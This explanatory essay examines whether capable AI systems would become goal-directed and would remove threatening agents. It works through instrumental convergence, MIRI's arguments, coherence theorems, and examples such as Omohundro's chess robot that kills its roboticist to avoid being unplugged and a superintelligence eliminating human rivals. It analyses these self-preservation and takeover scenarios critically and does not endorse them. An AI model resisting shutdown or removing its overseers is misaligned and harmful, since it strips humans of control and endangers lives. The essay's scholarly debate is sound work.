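# Goal-directed behaviour in AI systems and the argument that they would eliminate threatening agents

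## The argument and the terms it uses

A well-known argument about advanced artificial intelligence holds that a capable AI system would remove the people or rival AI systems that could interfere with its objectives. If interference would make an objective harder to reach, then acting against whoever might interfere is one way of reaching it, even for a system with no malice. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the underlying ideas between 2008 and 2012. *The Problem* (2025) is a recent statement of the argument for general readers by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose research scientists expect catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. How much the argument proves depends a good deal on whether the person making it assumes the objective, derives it from some other fact about the system, or infers it from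 the system's behaviour.

### The stadium builder

Suppose that an AI system builds football stadiums on its own. Suppliers let it down and it finds others. Residents, planners and politicians want incompatible things, and it negotiates with all of them. When money runs short it gives up a magnificent statue at the entrance so that it can finish the stands. The example comes from *MIRI’s “The Problem” hinges on diagnostic dilution*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong whose author uses it to object to MIRI's reasoning. It also serves well for laying the reasoning out, because it keeps apart three claims that are easy to run together:

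- **X:** the system completes a long-horizon task (it builds stadiums).
- **Y:** the system shows goal-directed behaviour.
- **A:** the system seeks to eliminate threatening agents.

A long-horizon task is one that takes many dependent steps over a long time, with obstacles that nobody can fully foresee. X means only that the system completes such a task. It does not include the claim that the system has the goal of building stadiums, though readers tend to interpret it that way. One commenter under the essay asked what would happen if developers had meant to instil the goal of building stadiums legally but had accidentally instilled the goal of building them regardless of the law. The author replied that the example describes a system that builds stadiums without assuming it has that goal, and leaves open whether the system wants to build them, or in what way.

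People want to know P(A | X), the probability that A is true of a system given that X is. Hardly anyone argues directly from X to A. They usually argue from X to Y and then from Y to A, and the meaning of Y varies more between writers than that of the other claims.

### Behaving as if one had a goal, and having one

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that keeps steering the world towards a particular outcome and adapts when obstacles arise. MIRI uses nearly the same definition, under which a system exhibits goal-oriented behaviour if it "persistently modifies the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome", and it needs no human-like desires or emotions to do so. The idea is much older than the debate about AI and appears in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves through feedback. *Goal-directedness*, from Principia Cybernetica Web, defines goals as states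 of affairs that a system tries to achieve and maintain "in spite of obstacles or perturbations". On that definition a thermostat has a goal, since it brings the room back to twenty degrees after someone opens a window.

A goal-directed agent is a system whose pursuit of a goal explains what it does across many situations, including ones it has never met. Goal-directed behaviour on one task is not enough to establish this. If a system building a stadium replaces a supplier, we still don't know what it would do if the client cancelled the project, or if engineers came to switch it off halfway through.

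Two stadium builders might have identical records until their projects are cancelled. One then archives the drawings and stops, while the other looks for a new client, contests the decision and keeps pouring concrete. Before the cancellation, X and Y were true of both builders, and no one watching the building site could have told them apart. But A is a prediction about situations like the cancellation, where the two differ. So it matters whether a writer uses "goal-directed" to describe the behaviour or the agent, and Y, as stated above, is a claim only about the behaviour.

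### Final goals, instrumental goals and convergence

A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal, or subgoal, is one it pursues because doing so helps achieve something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives deliberately odd examples of final goals that an artificial mind could have, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. His example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return. Nobody has a drive to fill one out, but people do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with things they care about.

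The same outcome can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. If the stadium builder's final goal is a finished stadium, buying steel is instrumental. If the final goal is a satisfied client, the stadium is also instrumental, and the builder has no reason to build it once the client no longer wants it.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Bostrom claims that attaining any of several instrumental values would make an agent more likely to realise its goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. He infers that these values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a more intelligent agent is more likely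 to notice which means would serve its ends.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the claim about what would help an agent reach its goals "Goal Realization" and the claim about what agents will in fact pursue "Goal Pursuit". Many writers state only Goal Realization when they define instrumental convergence. For instance, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, define it as the claim that certain subgoals (acquiring resources, self-improvement, resisting shutdown) are useful for a wide variety of final goals. They then treat the thesis as support for expecting advanced systems to pursue those subgoals. An argument for A needs Goal Pursuit, because A is about what a system seeks.

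Bostrom illustrates the thesis with self-preservation. He argues that an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future is more likely to achieve that goal if it is still around to act later. The agent therefore has a reason to preserve itself, even if it places no value on survival for its own sake.

### Threatening agents and threat removal

A threatening agent is a person, group or other AI that could stop, alter or outcompete a system and so lower its chance of achieving its goal. The agent need not be hostile. For the stadium builder, threatening agents might include a residents' association with a lawyer, a rival contractor bidding for the same cranes, and the engineer who can switch the system off or retrain it, even if that engineer is happy with its work. MIRI gives a broader example, in which humans in general threaten any superintelligent AI because they could build another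 with different goals.

Threat removal means destroying, disabling or disempowering a threatening agent, and it is one of several ways to respond to a threat. The stadium builder could instead comply with the residents' demands, move to a site where nobody objects, persuade them that the traffic will be tolerable, or offer them a park. Breaking into the association's accounts so that it can no longer pay its lawyer would be threat removal. All of these responses deal with an obstacle, but only the break-in makes A true.

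Threat removal is also only one kind of harm an AI could cause. MIRI describes three ways a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals could wipe out humanity, and only the one it calls competition for control involves treating people as threats. In the other two, the AI takes the air, water and energy that people need to live, or covers the planet with machinery whose waste heat makes it uninhabitable. An objection to the step from goals to threat removal therefore doesn't address those two, which need their own assessment.

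### Where goal-directedness enters

Goal-directedness can be a starting assumption, a link in the middle of the chain, or the thing an observer concludes at the end.

The founding papers assume from the start that AI systems have goals. The abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) describes drives that will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design", but the first drives the paper derives belong to "goal-seeking systems". Omohundro makes the assumption explicit in the published transcript of a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He defines an intelligent system as one that is attempting to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, and adds that he does not care what the goal is or whether the system runs on neural networks or theorem provers. His argument therefore covers any design and any goal, but every system it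 covers has a goal by definition.

Omohundro later argues that a self-improving system would come to make its goals explicit and consistent, because inconsistent preferences lead it to waste resources. But waste, in his account, is a loss by the system's own values, so the argument assumes a system that already has values.

Bostrom's thesis also applies only to agents that have goals. He offers it as a way to predict what a superintelligent agent would do when nobody knows its final goals. His two other methods of prediction rely on knowing either what goals its designers engineered into it or what motivations it inherited from a human brain it copies.

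Later authors have stated the assumption explicitly. One example is *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Its first numbered premise is that, if anyone develops superhuman AI, at least some such systems are likely to be goal-directed, meaning that they systematically choose actions that make some states of the world more probable than others. AI Impacts then lists reasons for believing this. The larger argument still depends on the premise, but readers can see it and dispute it.

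Goal-directedness is the middle step of the argument in MIRI's essay *The Problem*. MIRI published the essay on its website in February 2025 and reposted it on LessWrong the month before a book on the same subject came out. The second section argues that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour, which is the step from X to Y in the notation above. It then uses goal-directedness as a premise, arguing that a system that is highly capable and "goal-oriented at all" is liable to treat anything that could interfere with its goal as a threat. The third section argues that the goals will probably be the wrong ones. In the fourth, MIRI expects that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate all its rivals for good if it had an easy way to do so. This is the step from Y to A, and it relies on the added premise about wrong goals. Each step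 needs its own support, and Y must mean the same thing in both, whether that is goal-directed behaviour or a goal-directed agent.

The claim that goal-directed agents remove threats does not imply that anything that removes a threat is goal-directed. An electric fence, for example, has no goals, but it can disable a boar that would have flattened it. So if an AI agent in a test disables the program that monitors it, the claim does not justify concluding that the agent was trying to protect its mission.

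Goal-directed agents may usually remove threats even if many of the systems that remove threats are not goal-directed agents. Suppose a laboratory tests ten goal-directed agents and ninety other systems. Nine of the ten agents disable their monitor, and so do nine of the other systems, because of faulty scripts or because a user told them to. Then 90% of the goal-directed agents removed a threat, but half of the eighteen systems that did so are not goal-directed agents.

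The same caution applies to claims about what is typical. In the comments under the stadium essay, its author pointed out that the agents in catastrophe arguments may typically succeed at long tasks, but it does not follow that systems that succeed at long tasks typically cause catastrophe.

### Why the order matters

*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) condenses the case for self-protection that Omohundro had made in a paper years earlier. The sentence begins "If your goal is to play good chess" and ends with the advice to keep oneself from being turned off. Most people would probably accept it, but because the goal is a condition, the sentence implies nothing about a chess program that lacks that goal. Whether such a program is safe has to be decided on other grounds.

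Bales and colleagues note that instrumental convergence relies on the assumption that AI systems will have goals, and suggest that this assumption may deserve more scrutiny than it has had. They report two opposing views. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report on power-seeking AI, argues that goals are so useful for complex work that developers will build systems that have them, or training will produce such systems unintentionally. Eric Drexler replies that advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense is both possible and desirable. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists whether advanced AI will be agentic by default among the key open questions. Thorstad notes that many arguments from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit rely on the assumption that artificial agents are well modelled as having and optimising goals, often in the strict sense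 of maximising expected utility (the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed).

Where the assumption enters the argument also determines which evidence is relevant to which dispute. Someone who doubts that the stadium builder is a goal-directed agent is not disputing Bostrom's thesis, which starts from the assumption that an agent has goals. Someone who accepts that the builder is goal-directed may still doubt that it would harm the residents' association rather than, say, offer it a park. An observer who infers a goal from the removal of a threat cannot then cite that goal as independent support for the claim that the system was bound to remove the threat. The inferred goal must be tested by whether it predicts what the system does on occasions that were not used to infer it.

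## Whether goal-directedness can be derived rather than assumed

MIRI gives two reasons for expecting a superintelligent AI to show goal-oriented behaviour. The first is that such behaviour is useful, and the leading AI companies are deliberately trying to produce it. The second, which MIRI gives more weight, is that solving long-horizon problems is the same thing as behaving in a goal-oriented way. If that is right, nobody has to assume that a capable AI will be goal-directed, because any system that can do long tasks already is.

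MIRI argues that plans keep failing in a large and surprising world, so a system needs two things to finish a long, complicated task. It needs general skill at anticipating obstacles and adapting to them, and a disposition to keep going without getting distracted or losing motivation. MIRI's example of both is Stockfish, the top chess program. Stockfish always plays to win, whatever its opponent does, but it is extremely flexible about how. It looks many moves ahead for trouble and changes its plan at once when an opponent blocks it. Since Stockfish can only play chess, goal-orientedness clearly isn't sufficient for superintelligence, but MIRI considers it "very close to necessary".

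A common reason for doubting this argument is that ChatGPT didn't seem particularly goal-oriented. People who noticed this also tended to notice that it was bad at long projects, such as large engineering jobs or a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. MIRI thinks the two observations are connected, and that AI systems will look more goal-oriented as they get better at long projects.

### How much the definition proves

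A system that builds a stadium over three years, replacing suppliers as they fail, meets MIRI's definition of goal-oriented behaviour almost automatically. Inferring goal-oriented behaviour from the system's ability to do this is therefore safe, but only because the definition adds very little to that ability. Any further conclusion drawn from the system's goal-oriented behaviour could have been drawn directly from the fact that it builds stadiums.

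The claim that a system is disposed to keep going is stronger than the claim that it can finish long tasks, because a disposition covers what the system would do in circumstances that haven't come up. MIRI concludes that smarter-than-human AIs are very likely to "stubbornly reorient towards particular targets" whatever happens to their plans. Suppose two builders have identical records of finishing stadiums, but when a client cancels a project, one stops and the other keeps pouring concrete. Both have the persistence that long tasks require, but only the second keeps its target after the client changes their mind. A record of finished stadiums therefore doesn't establish that a builder is the kind of goal-directed agent MIRI describes.

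Stockfish doesn't help to separate the two. Its aim stays fixed across an enormous number of situations, but all of them are chess positions. The program chooses among legal moves, and nothing in its search represents the person about to switch off the computer. MIRI could fairly answer that a general AI would lack this limitation, since it has to apply its planning to a wide range of tasks. A general AI could then probably reason about its own cancellation, but we still wouldn't know which builder it would resemble.

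### The money pump

Coherence arguments are another attempt to derive goal-directedness from competence, but without reference to long tasks. According to these arguments, an agent whose choices do not fit expected-utility maximisation will accept avoidable losses. The simplest version is the money pump.

Suppose the stadium builder must choose among three steel contracts, A, B and C. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay £100 to swap any contract for one it prefers. It starts with A.

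1. A broker offers C in exchange for A and £100. The builder prefers C to A, so it accepts.
2. The broker offers B in exchange for C and £100. The builder prefers B to C, so it accepts.
3. The broker offers A in exchange for B and £100. The builder prefers A to B, so it accepts.

The builder now holds contract A, as it did at the start, and has £300 less. Ten rounds would cost it £3,000. No set of numbers could represent these preferences, because that would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), and no number is greater than itself.

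AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the same money-pump argument with apples, pears and quinces, and includes the condition that losing the money must be a loss by the agent's own standards, for instance because the agent could have spent it on more fruit.

Coherence arguments also cover choices under uncertainty, and here people usually cite a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. The theorem has four axioms. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out cycles like the builder's. Continuity and independence constrain how preferences respond to changes in the probabilities. If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is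 a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

Here o₁ to oₙ are the possible outcomes and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. If steel on time has a utility of 10, late steel 6 and no steel 0, a contract with a 70% chance of steel on time and a 30% chance of none has an expected utility of 7. The builder should therefore prefer it to a contract that guarantees late steel, which has an expected utility of 6.

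The argument applied to AI is that if a superintelligent agent had an inconsistency that people could notice and exploit, the agent could notice it too and would presumably fix it. So it should look to us like an expected-utility maximiser. Many people regard such maximisers as dangerous, so they conclude that any sufficiently intelligent AI would be dangerous by default.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

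Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objects that the conclusion about utility maximisation is true of everything. Take any policy, which is a rule that gives the agent's action for every possible history of the world up to that point. Then define a utility function over histories h and actions a:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

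Suppose a utility function is built from an agent's own policy, so that following the policy earns 1 at every step and departing from it earns less. A robot that lies on the floor and twitches left, right, right would score 3 out of 3 under the function built from its policy, while a robot that twitched left, left, right would score at most 2 under the same function. The first robot is therefore a perfect utility maximiser, but nobody would call it goal-directed. It also can't be money-pumped, because it wants nothing that anyone could offer it in a trade.

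The construction needs a small change when the agent's actions affect how long it runs. Suppose the policy switches the robot off at step 3 of a possible ten. Following the policy earns 3 points, one for each step. A robot that refused to switch itself off would miss the point at step 3 but could earn seven more by following the policy from step 4 onwards, for a total of 9. To keep the policy optimal, the utility function must give no points after the first departure from the policy. Refusing then earns only 2, so the policy is optimal again.

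Of the two stadium builders, the one that stops could have a utility function that awards 1 for archiving the drawings after a cancellation, and the other could have one that awards 1 for pouring concrete. Each would maximise its function perfectly. Someone who knew only that a stadium builder was coherent could not predict which of these it would do, or whether it would do anything to a threat such as the residents' association. They would also need to know what its utility function rewards, which the coherence argument leaves completely open.

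Shah regards the theorem as a way of describing choices compactly. With ten possible outcomes there are 45 pairs to compare, but a single ranking of the ten describes all of a transitive agent's choices. When the options are lotteries over those outcomes, there are infinitely many comparisons, and ten numbers still suffice if the axioms hold. Shah also gives a thought experiment that I think counts against deriving AI risk from the theorem alone. If the world is deterministic and the AI predicts it perfectly, probabilities drop out and little remains of the axioms except transitivity, which requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. It would be very odd if one could show from this that an AI will take over the world.

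Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed agents. He also expects that an AI with an explicitly written utility function would usually behave in a goal-directed way, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple. But he argues that these are empirical claims about AI systems and the people who build them, so they need empirical support.

### Ruling out the strange utility functions

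An obvious objection is that the twitching robot's utility function shouldn't count. Real agents care about how things turn out, the objection goes, so we should only allow utility functions over states of the world, meaning what the world is like at a given time. An agent that pays to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco ends where it began with less money, and its preferences over places look circular.

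But considering only preferences about snapshots of the world excludes sensible preferences about histories. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines an airline announcing that it has money-pumped a customer who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home. The customer isn't worried, because she wanted to spend some time in Paris and then come back. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who broadly sides with Shah, gives the example of an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. No single snapshot could settle whether she succeeded, since the records might be lost or forged.

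One could try to exclude silly histories, for example by distinguishing only outcomes that somebody might plausibly care about. Hardly anyone cares exactly how a robot twitches, so this would rule out the robot's special utility function. Defenders of coherence arguments make a related point about training. A training process that grades an AI on later results will penalise strategies that run in circles, even if some exotic preference would justify them. I find this persuasive as far as it goes, but both repairs depend mostly on a premise about what AI systems will care about. Once someone has a reason to believe that an AI cares mainly about future outcomes, the coherence argument helps to explain how it will pursue them, but the argument doesn't supply that reason.

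### Whether the theorems apply to AI at all

Shah accepts that coherence theorems show what their defenders say, but disputes what follows. Elliott Thornley and Dan H dispute that the theorems show this in *There are no coherence theorems*, arguing that the theorems people cite don't mention avoidable losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, assumes a set of axioms and shows that a utility function exists. Showing that an agent will lose something by violating an axiom requires a separate money pump for that axiom.

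Thornley's strongest objection is to the assumption of completeness. Suppose that an agent prefers steel contract A to a slightly worse version, A−, but has no settled preference between either of them and a very different contract, B. It might swap A for B and then B for A−, which would leave it worse off than when it started. Thornley points out that the agent can prevent this with a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, it would refuse A−. The agent then suffers no avoidable loss, but its preferences remain incomplete, so no single utility function represents them.

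The philosopher Adam Bales reaches a similar verdict about the claim that an advanced AI must act as if it were maximising expected utility in order to avoid exploitation. A system that is open to exploitation also may not change because of it. AI Impacts lists the conditions an inconsistent system would have to meet before it reformed itself. The system must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if the inconsistency lies in a logical relation among all its preferences. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to be worth dealing with. The prospect of loss must motivate the system, which might instead infer that losing money is good because a series of individually good trades led to it. The system must also be able to alter its own preferences. A builder that never meets the broker fails at least the condition about realistic losses.

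### Grace's reply: a force towards coherence

Grace accepts Shah's construction but denies that it settles the matter. She thinks Shah's argument is about logical implication, while people who worry about AI want to know what is probable. Even if coherence rules out no behaviour, it might still make some behaviours much more likely than others.

Her main point is that looking coherent from the outside is different from being coherent. She imagines a creature whose twitching doesn't serve its actual preferences. An observer can invent a utility function under which every twitch is optimal. But if the creature notices that it is thwarting itself and can change, it will change, and so will its behaviour.

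In Grace's example, a household assistant called Assistant-Bot offers to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, agrees to pay $7 for a version that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week, a dollar more than the basic price, for morning classes that the discount prevents him from attending. The bot may have wanted exactly this sequence. But if it wants its owner to have both money and a good membership, and is weighing these inconsistently from one decision to the next, it has a reason to become more consistent. Its makers also have a reason to make it so, and a competitor with a more consistent bot will have an advantage. Grace mentions all three as possible sources of pressure towards coherence.

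She thinks more coherence would probably also mean more goal-directedness. If a creature is willing to trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue balls, becoming more coherent is more likely to make it value a red ball at exactly twelve blue ones than to give it a passion for some elaborate sequence of trades, or for riding a dolphin. Its preferences stay close to what they were, but it wastes less, so it pursues the outcomes it already favoured more effectively.

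Grace cautions that nobody knows how strong the force towards consistency is, and that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years of exposure to it. A system with nothing like preferences may not be subject to it at all. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) adds that changing preferences to remove a conflict might not even reduce inconsistency. Her example is a creature that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. Suppose it notices a conflict between oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. It now values bananas, oranges and pears equally, but it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular.

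In their exchange about the 2021 essay, Grace and Shah disagreed less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Both accept that a system with weak or conflicting goals faces some pressure to become more strongly goal-directed, and both are unsure how much. Shah objected to the earlier step of inferring that a system has goals because it is intelligent, and the pressure Grace describes doesn't affect a system that has no goals.

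Ngo raised a more basic objection in the discussion under Grace's essay. Grace's reply to Shah depends on internal preferences that are distinct from behaviour, and Ngo doesn't think anyone, including Grace, has explained what those are in a real system. He compares utility to the health points of characters in a video game. One could prove theorems about health points, and a similar quantity might help doctors decide whom to treat first. But a surgeon trying to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about cells, tissues or metabolism. Ngo fears that talk of utility functions similarly hides our ignorance of goals.

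Grace answers the charge that internal preferences are meaningless with an example of two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea, and will probably drive off eventually. That seems right, and it shows that internal conflict can be real and can predict later behaviour, but it doesn't show how to find such a conflict in a neural network. Grace also suggests that whether something counts as a preference may depend on whether it tends to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This is very close to the definition of a goal-directed agent. If a system must have preferences in that sense before the force applies, then the argument assumes some of the goal-directedness it was supposed to derive.

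### Modelling a system as if it had a goal

Ronny Fernandez tries to defend the link between utility and goals differently. He proposes that a system is goal-directed when treating it as a utility maximiser is the best way to predict it. He agrees that every system maximises some utility function, but points out that treating most systems as maximisers is a terrible way to predict them. A program that repeatedly prints "twitch" is enough to predict the twitching robot. A program that modelled the whole world and searched for the action whose consequences best matched the robot's special utility function would be far longer and no more accurate. For a chess program, though, asking which move would help it win gives a decent forecast quickly, while working through its code by hand would take far too long. Fernandez expects most systems more intelligent than us to qualify as goal-directed, and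 to pursue resources and survival as a result.

Shah replied that many people without technical training, including some of his relatives, have no better model of a laptop than that it is pursuing some goal, yet this is no reason for them to worry that their laptops will take over the world. When a prediction method works best for someone who knows very little, that may reflect their lack of knowledge.

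Fernandez has a second version that avoids the laptop problem. It uses the shortest program that predicts the system's behaviour, rather than the best model for a particular observer, so the ignorance of Shah's relatives doesn't affect the result. But the shortest program depends on which behaviour it has to predict. Before the cancellation, "it does whatever gets the stadium built" may be the shortest good description of both stadium builders, but afterwards it is wrong about one of them. To know in advance that the description will stay accurate, we would need to know how the system behaves when someone cancels its project, which is what we were hoping to predict. Researchers have developed formal measures of goal-directedness along these lines, with the same difficulty of choosing which situations to measure.

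### Economic demand

If goal-directedness follows from neither the definition of long tasks nor the mathematics of choice, the remaining arguments for it are empirical. The simplest is that people will pay for goal-directed systems. As Grace explains it, a system without goals might do nearly the same intellectual work, but a person would have to look at the objective, decide what needs doing and ask for each piece. A goal-directed system does that high-level planning too. It can also find approaches that no person would have suggested, as the Go program AlphaGo did with a famous move against a human champion.

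This is a good reason to expect goal-directed behaviour from an AI and its user taken together, but Shah notes that the AI need not supply all the direction. A person could decide each morning what the system should do, and the system could plan only for that day. Together they might build a stadium over three years without the AI ever having an aim that lasted beyond the evening. He doesn't claim this would be safe, since a lot can happen in a day. He also concedes that people will be tempted to delegate most decisions to an AI that is much more intelligent than they are. Competition adds to the temptation, because waiting for human approval is slow.

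There is also demand for systems that are less strongly goal-directed. Grace describes a range of systems for keeping a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, from a thermostat, to one that cleverly opens and closes the windows, to one that buys research and builds a mining empire. No physical system can maximise utility perfectly, because the calculations are intractable, so she uses "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes towards a goal without being a true maximiser. She imagines a house-tidying robot near the weak end of the range, made from a vast number of rules of the form "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It could tidy reliably, but it would have no tendency to find strange new ways of getting the house tidy or to make itself more single-minded.

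A customer might well prefer a robot that isn't a maximiser. If maximisers are dangerous whenever someone specifies their goal slightly wrong, they will also cause many smaller, costly surprises, which buyers dislike. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in ways nobody foresaw. Grace concludes that the most profitable level of goal-directedness is probably below the maximum, though it may still be higher than is good for everyone else, because some of the harm falls on people who aren't customers.

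### Training

Training could produce goal-directed agents whether or not anyone wants them. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system for good results and adjust it so that it earns more reward. In theory, this seems likely to produce an agent that chooses whatever actions lead to the most total reward over time. Shah initially thought that the systems of the day were not like this. They mostly repeated behaviour that had worked before and did badly in unfamiliar situations. Training also took place in episodes, after which everything was reset. A system that spent an episode accumulating money for future episodes would score poorly in the current one, so training would select against it.

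That last argument is weaker than it looks, because a system that learns to value something because pursuing it earns reward may keep valuing it after the episode ends. Shah himself later became more confident that reinforcement learning could produce powerful AI, and this made him more inclined to expect such AI to be goal-directed, although he still didn't think the connection was clear. Developers now use reinforcement learning on language models, rewarding them for answers and programs that a computer can check. When reward depends on the result, training favours systems that get results, which is the kind of premise that the coherence argument lacked.

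Language models also learn by imitating people, and people have goals. To predict what a determined person would do in a new situation, a model may have to do much the same planning as that person. Shah replied that an imitator's goals would still come from the person it imitates. If it is uncertain what the person would do and can keep learning from them, it changes course when they do, and it has less reason to protect a goal of its own. A model that imitates from a fixed set of past examples is less reassuring, because it may keep pursuing a goal after the person has dropped it.

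Some people point out that humans are the only general intelligence we know of, and humans are goal-directed. Shah considers this very weak evidence because it comes from a single case, or a few more counting animals such as octopuses. Evolution produced all of them through blind search, and AI developers use different methods.

Grace warns that these arguments may support different conclusions. Coherence pressure points towards utility maximisation, the kind of goal-directedness that gives a system an interest in controlling everything. Economic demand may favour much weaker pseudo-agents. In 2022 she didn't know what kind of system training most naturally produces, but guessed that the models of that time were closer to the robot with the long list of rules. It would therefore be a mistake to count the three arguments as separate support for one conclusion. She also notes that each pressure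 has a particular strength and that disaster would require a particular amount of goal-directedness. Without estimates of these, one can't tell whether the pressures are enough. I think rewarding results has since strengthened the argument from training, but mainly as an argument for goal-directed behaviour on the tasks that developers reward. The claim that this behaviour extends beyond those tasks is a separate hypothesis about goal generalisation.

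### Testing MIRI's prediction

MIRI's claim implies that AI systems should appear more goal-oriented as they get better at long tasks. MIRI cites OpenAI's o1, which does more long-term thinking and planning than earlier language models and, according to MIRI, also acts more tenaciously. This fits the prediction, but it is only one comparison between generations of models, and it doesn't show whether o1 is tenacious in doing what the user asked or in pursuing a goal of its own.

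An obvious way to look for a trend toward goal-directedness is to measure how long a task AI systems can complete. A common approach is to time skilled people on a set of tasks, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Growth in that length is direct evidence that models are getting better at long tasks. Using it as evidence for goal-directedness is harder, partly because MIRI's definition makes success at long tasks and goal-oriented behaviour nearly the same thing. If completing longer tasks counts as being more goal-oriented by definition, the prediction that the two will increase together can't fail.

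A model can also become able to do longer tasks by making fewer mistakes. Suppose that a task is a chain of steps, that one failure ruins it, and that the model completes each step with probability p, independently of the others. The number of steps at which it succeeds half the time is n = ln(0.5) / ln(p). With p = 0.99, n is about 69. With p = 0.999, it is about 693. The model can now do tasks ten times as long only because its error rate per step fell. It has not become more persistent, since by assumption it never recovers from a setback.

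MIRI would reply that real projects aren't like this, because they involve unforeseen obstacles that a system has to recover from. I think that is correct, so success at messy real-world work is better evidence of goal-directed behaviour than completing a long but predictable list of tasks. Even then, some of the persistence may come from software around the model that restates the objective and restarts the model after a failure. A benchmark that only measures whether a model finishes its tasks also won't show what the model does when someone asks it to stop.

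A sharper test would measure long-task ability and attachment to a particular target separately. Researchers could give a project to each of several models that differ in how long a task they can complete, then cancel it halfway through. If long-task ability brings attachment to a particular target, the more capable models should look for a way to continue more often. If they instead stop at least as reliably as the weaker ones, then a system can become very good at long tasks without becoming the kind of agent that MIRI expects.

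## From having a goal to removing a threat

Even if a system really has a goal, and a person or rival AI could get in the way of it, the claim that the system would remove that person or AI needs a separate argument. The best-known version of that argument concerns a robot that plays chess.

### The chess robot

Omohundro (2008) opened his paper on the basic AI drives by asking what harm a chess-playing robot could do. He argued that, without special precautions, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for other people's safety. Its makers would not have programmed it to do any of this. A robot whose only goal is to play chess has a reason to stay plugged in, because it can't play when unplugged. In a talk on the paper the same year, Omohundro predicted that the robot would try to stop a person from unplugging it, but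 he did not take the argument further.

From 2012 onwards, Omohundro's versions of the argument go further. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a robot that forms the subgoal of "permanently stopping the roboticist" if it believes that the roboticist will keep trying to stop it. The robot's utility function rewards wins against good players and gives no negative weight to murder, so Omohundro concludes that the robot will become a killer.

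The argument moves from resistance to removal because the roboticist keeps trying to pull the plug. Blocking one attempt protects the robot only until the next, while killing the roboticist would prevent that person from trying again. The remark about murder means only that killing isn't bad in itself by the robot's standards. Killing could still be a poor way to win chess games. If the attack failed, the roboticist's colleagues would certainly pull the plug. If it succeeded, the police would come, and the robot might have lost the only person who knew how to repair its arm.

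Omohundro describes several less violent ways for a system to protect its goals. It can copy itself to other machines so that losing one copy matters less, although he expects each copy to keep protecting itself. A defeated system would rather accept changes that preserve some of its original goals than be destroyed, and a criminal system might agree to add law-abiding terms to its utility function to stay out of prison. He also points out that laws and enforcement usually keep human sociopaths from doing harm. The threat of punishment gives even someone who places no value on the victim a reason not to harm them.

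### Competition for control

Unlike the roboticist, who is a threat because of something they are doing, people in what MIRI calls competition for control are a threat because they could build a rival superintelligence. Even someone who has never heard of the first system is therefore part of the threat to it. MIRI expects the system to eliminate all its rivals if it has an "easy way" to do so.

*Instrumental Convergence*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, the book that followed MIRI's essay, argues that a second superintelligence might force the first to share the universe's resources, or might destroy it. The first system can't control when people will finish building a competitor, so it may have to act early, perhaps before it is ready. According to the supplement, such a system would also prefer reliable plans, especially those in which other agents make few relevant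 decisions.

This is a better argument for threat removal than the chess robot, because the system can't deal with the threat by hiding a plug. But the steps listed in the supplement are about limiting what people can do. The AI stops them from detonating nuclear weapons near its infrastructure and permanently removes their ability to create competing AIs. It could do much of this by destroying every advanced chip factory and guarding the ruins, while most people stayed alive. That would count as threat removal, but the argument needs a further step to show that the AI would kill everyone.

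*If Anyone Builds It* also considers keeping several superintelligences in balance so that none can dominate. It argues that once they had formed a coalition and divided up the resources, they wouldn't want to divide them again with newcomers, which would be bad for anyone outside the coalition. It also describes superintelligences that threaten one another and settle for shares of the resources, presumably because each could do a lot of damage if the others refused.

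### What the inference needs

Four things must hold before a goal gives a system sufficient reason to remove a threatening agent:

1. The goal extends past the interference. A builder that cares only about pouring today's concrete loses nothing if someone shuts it down tomorrow.
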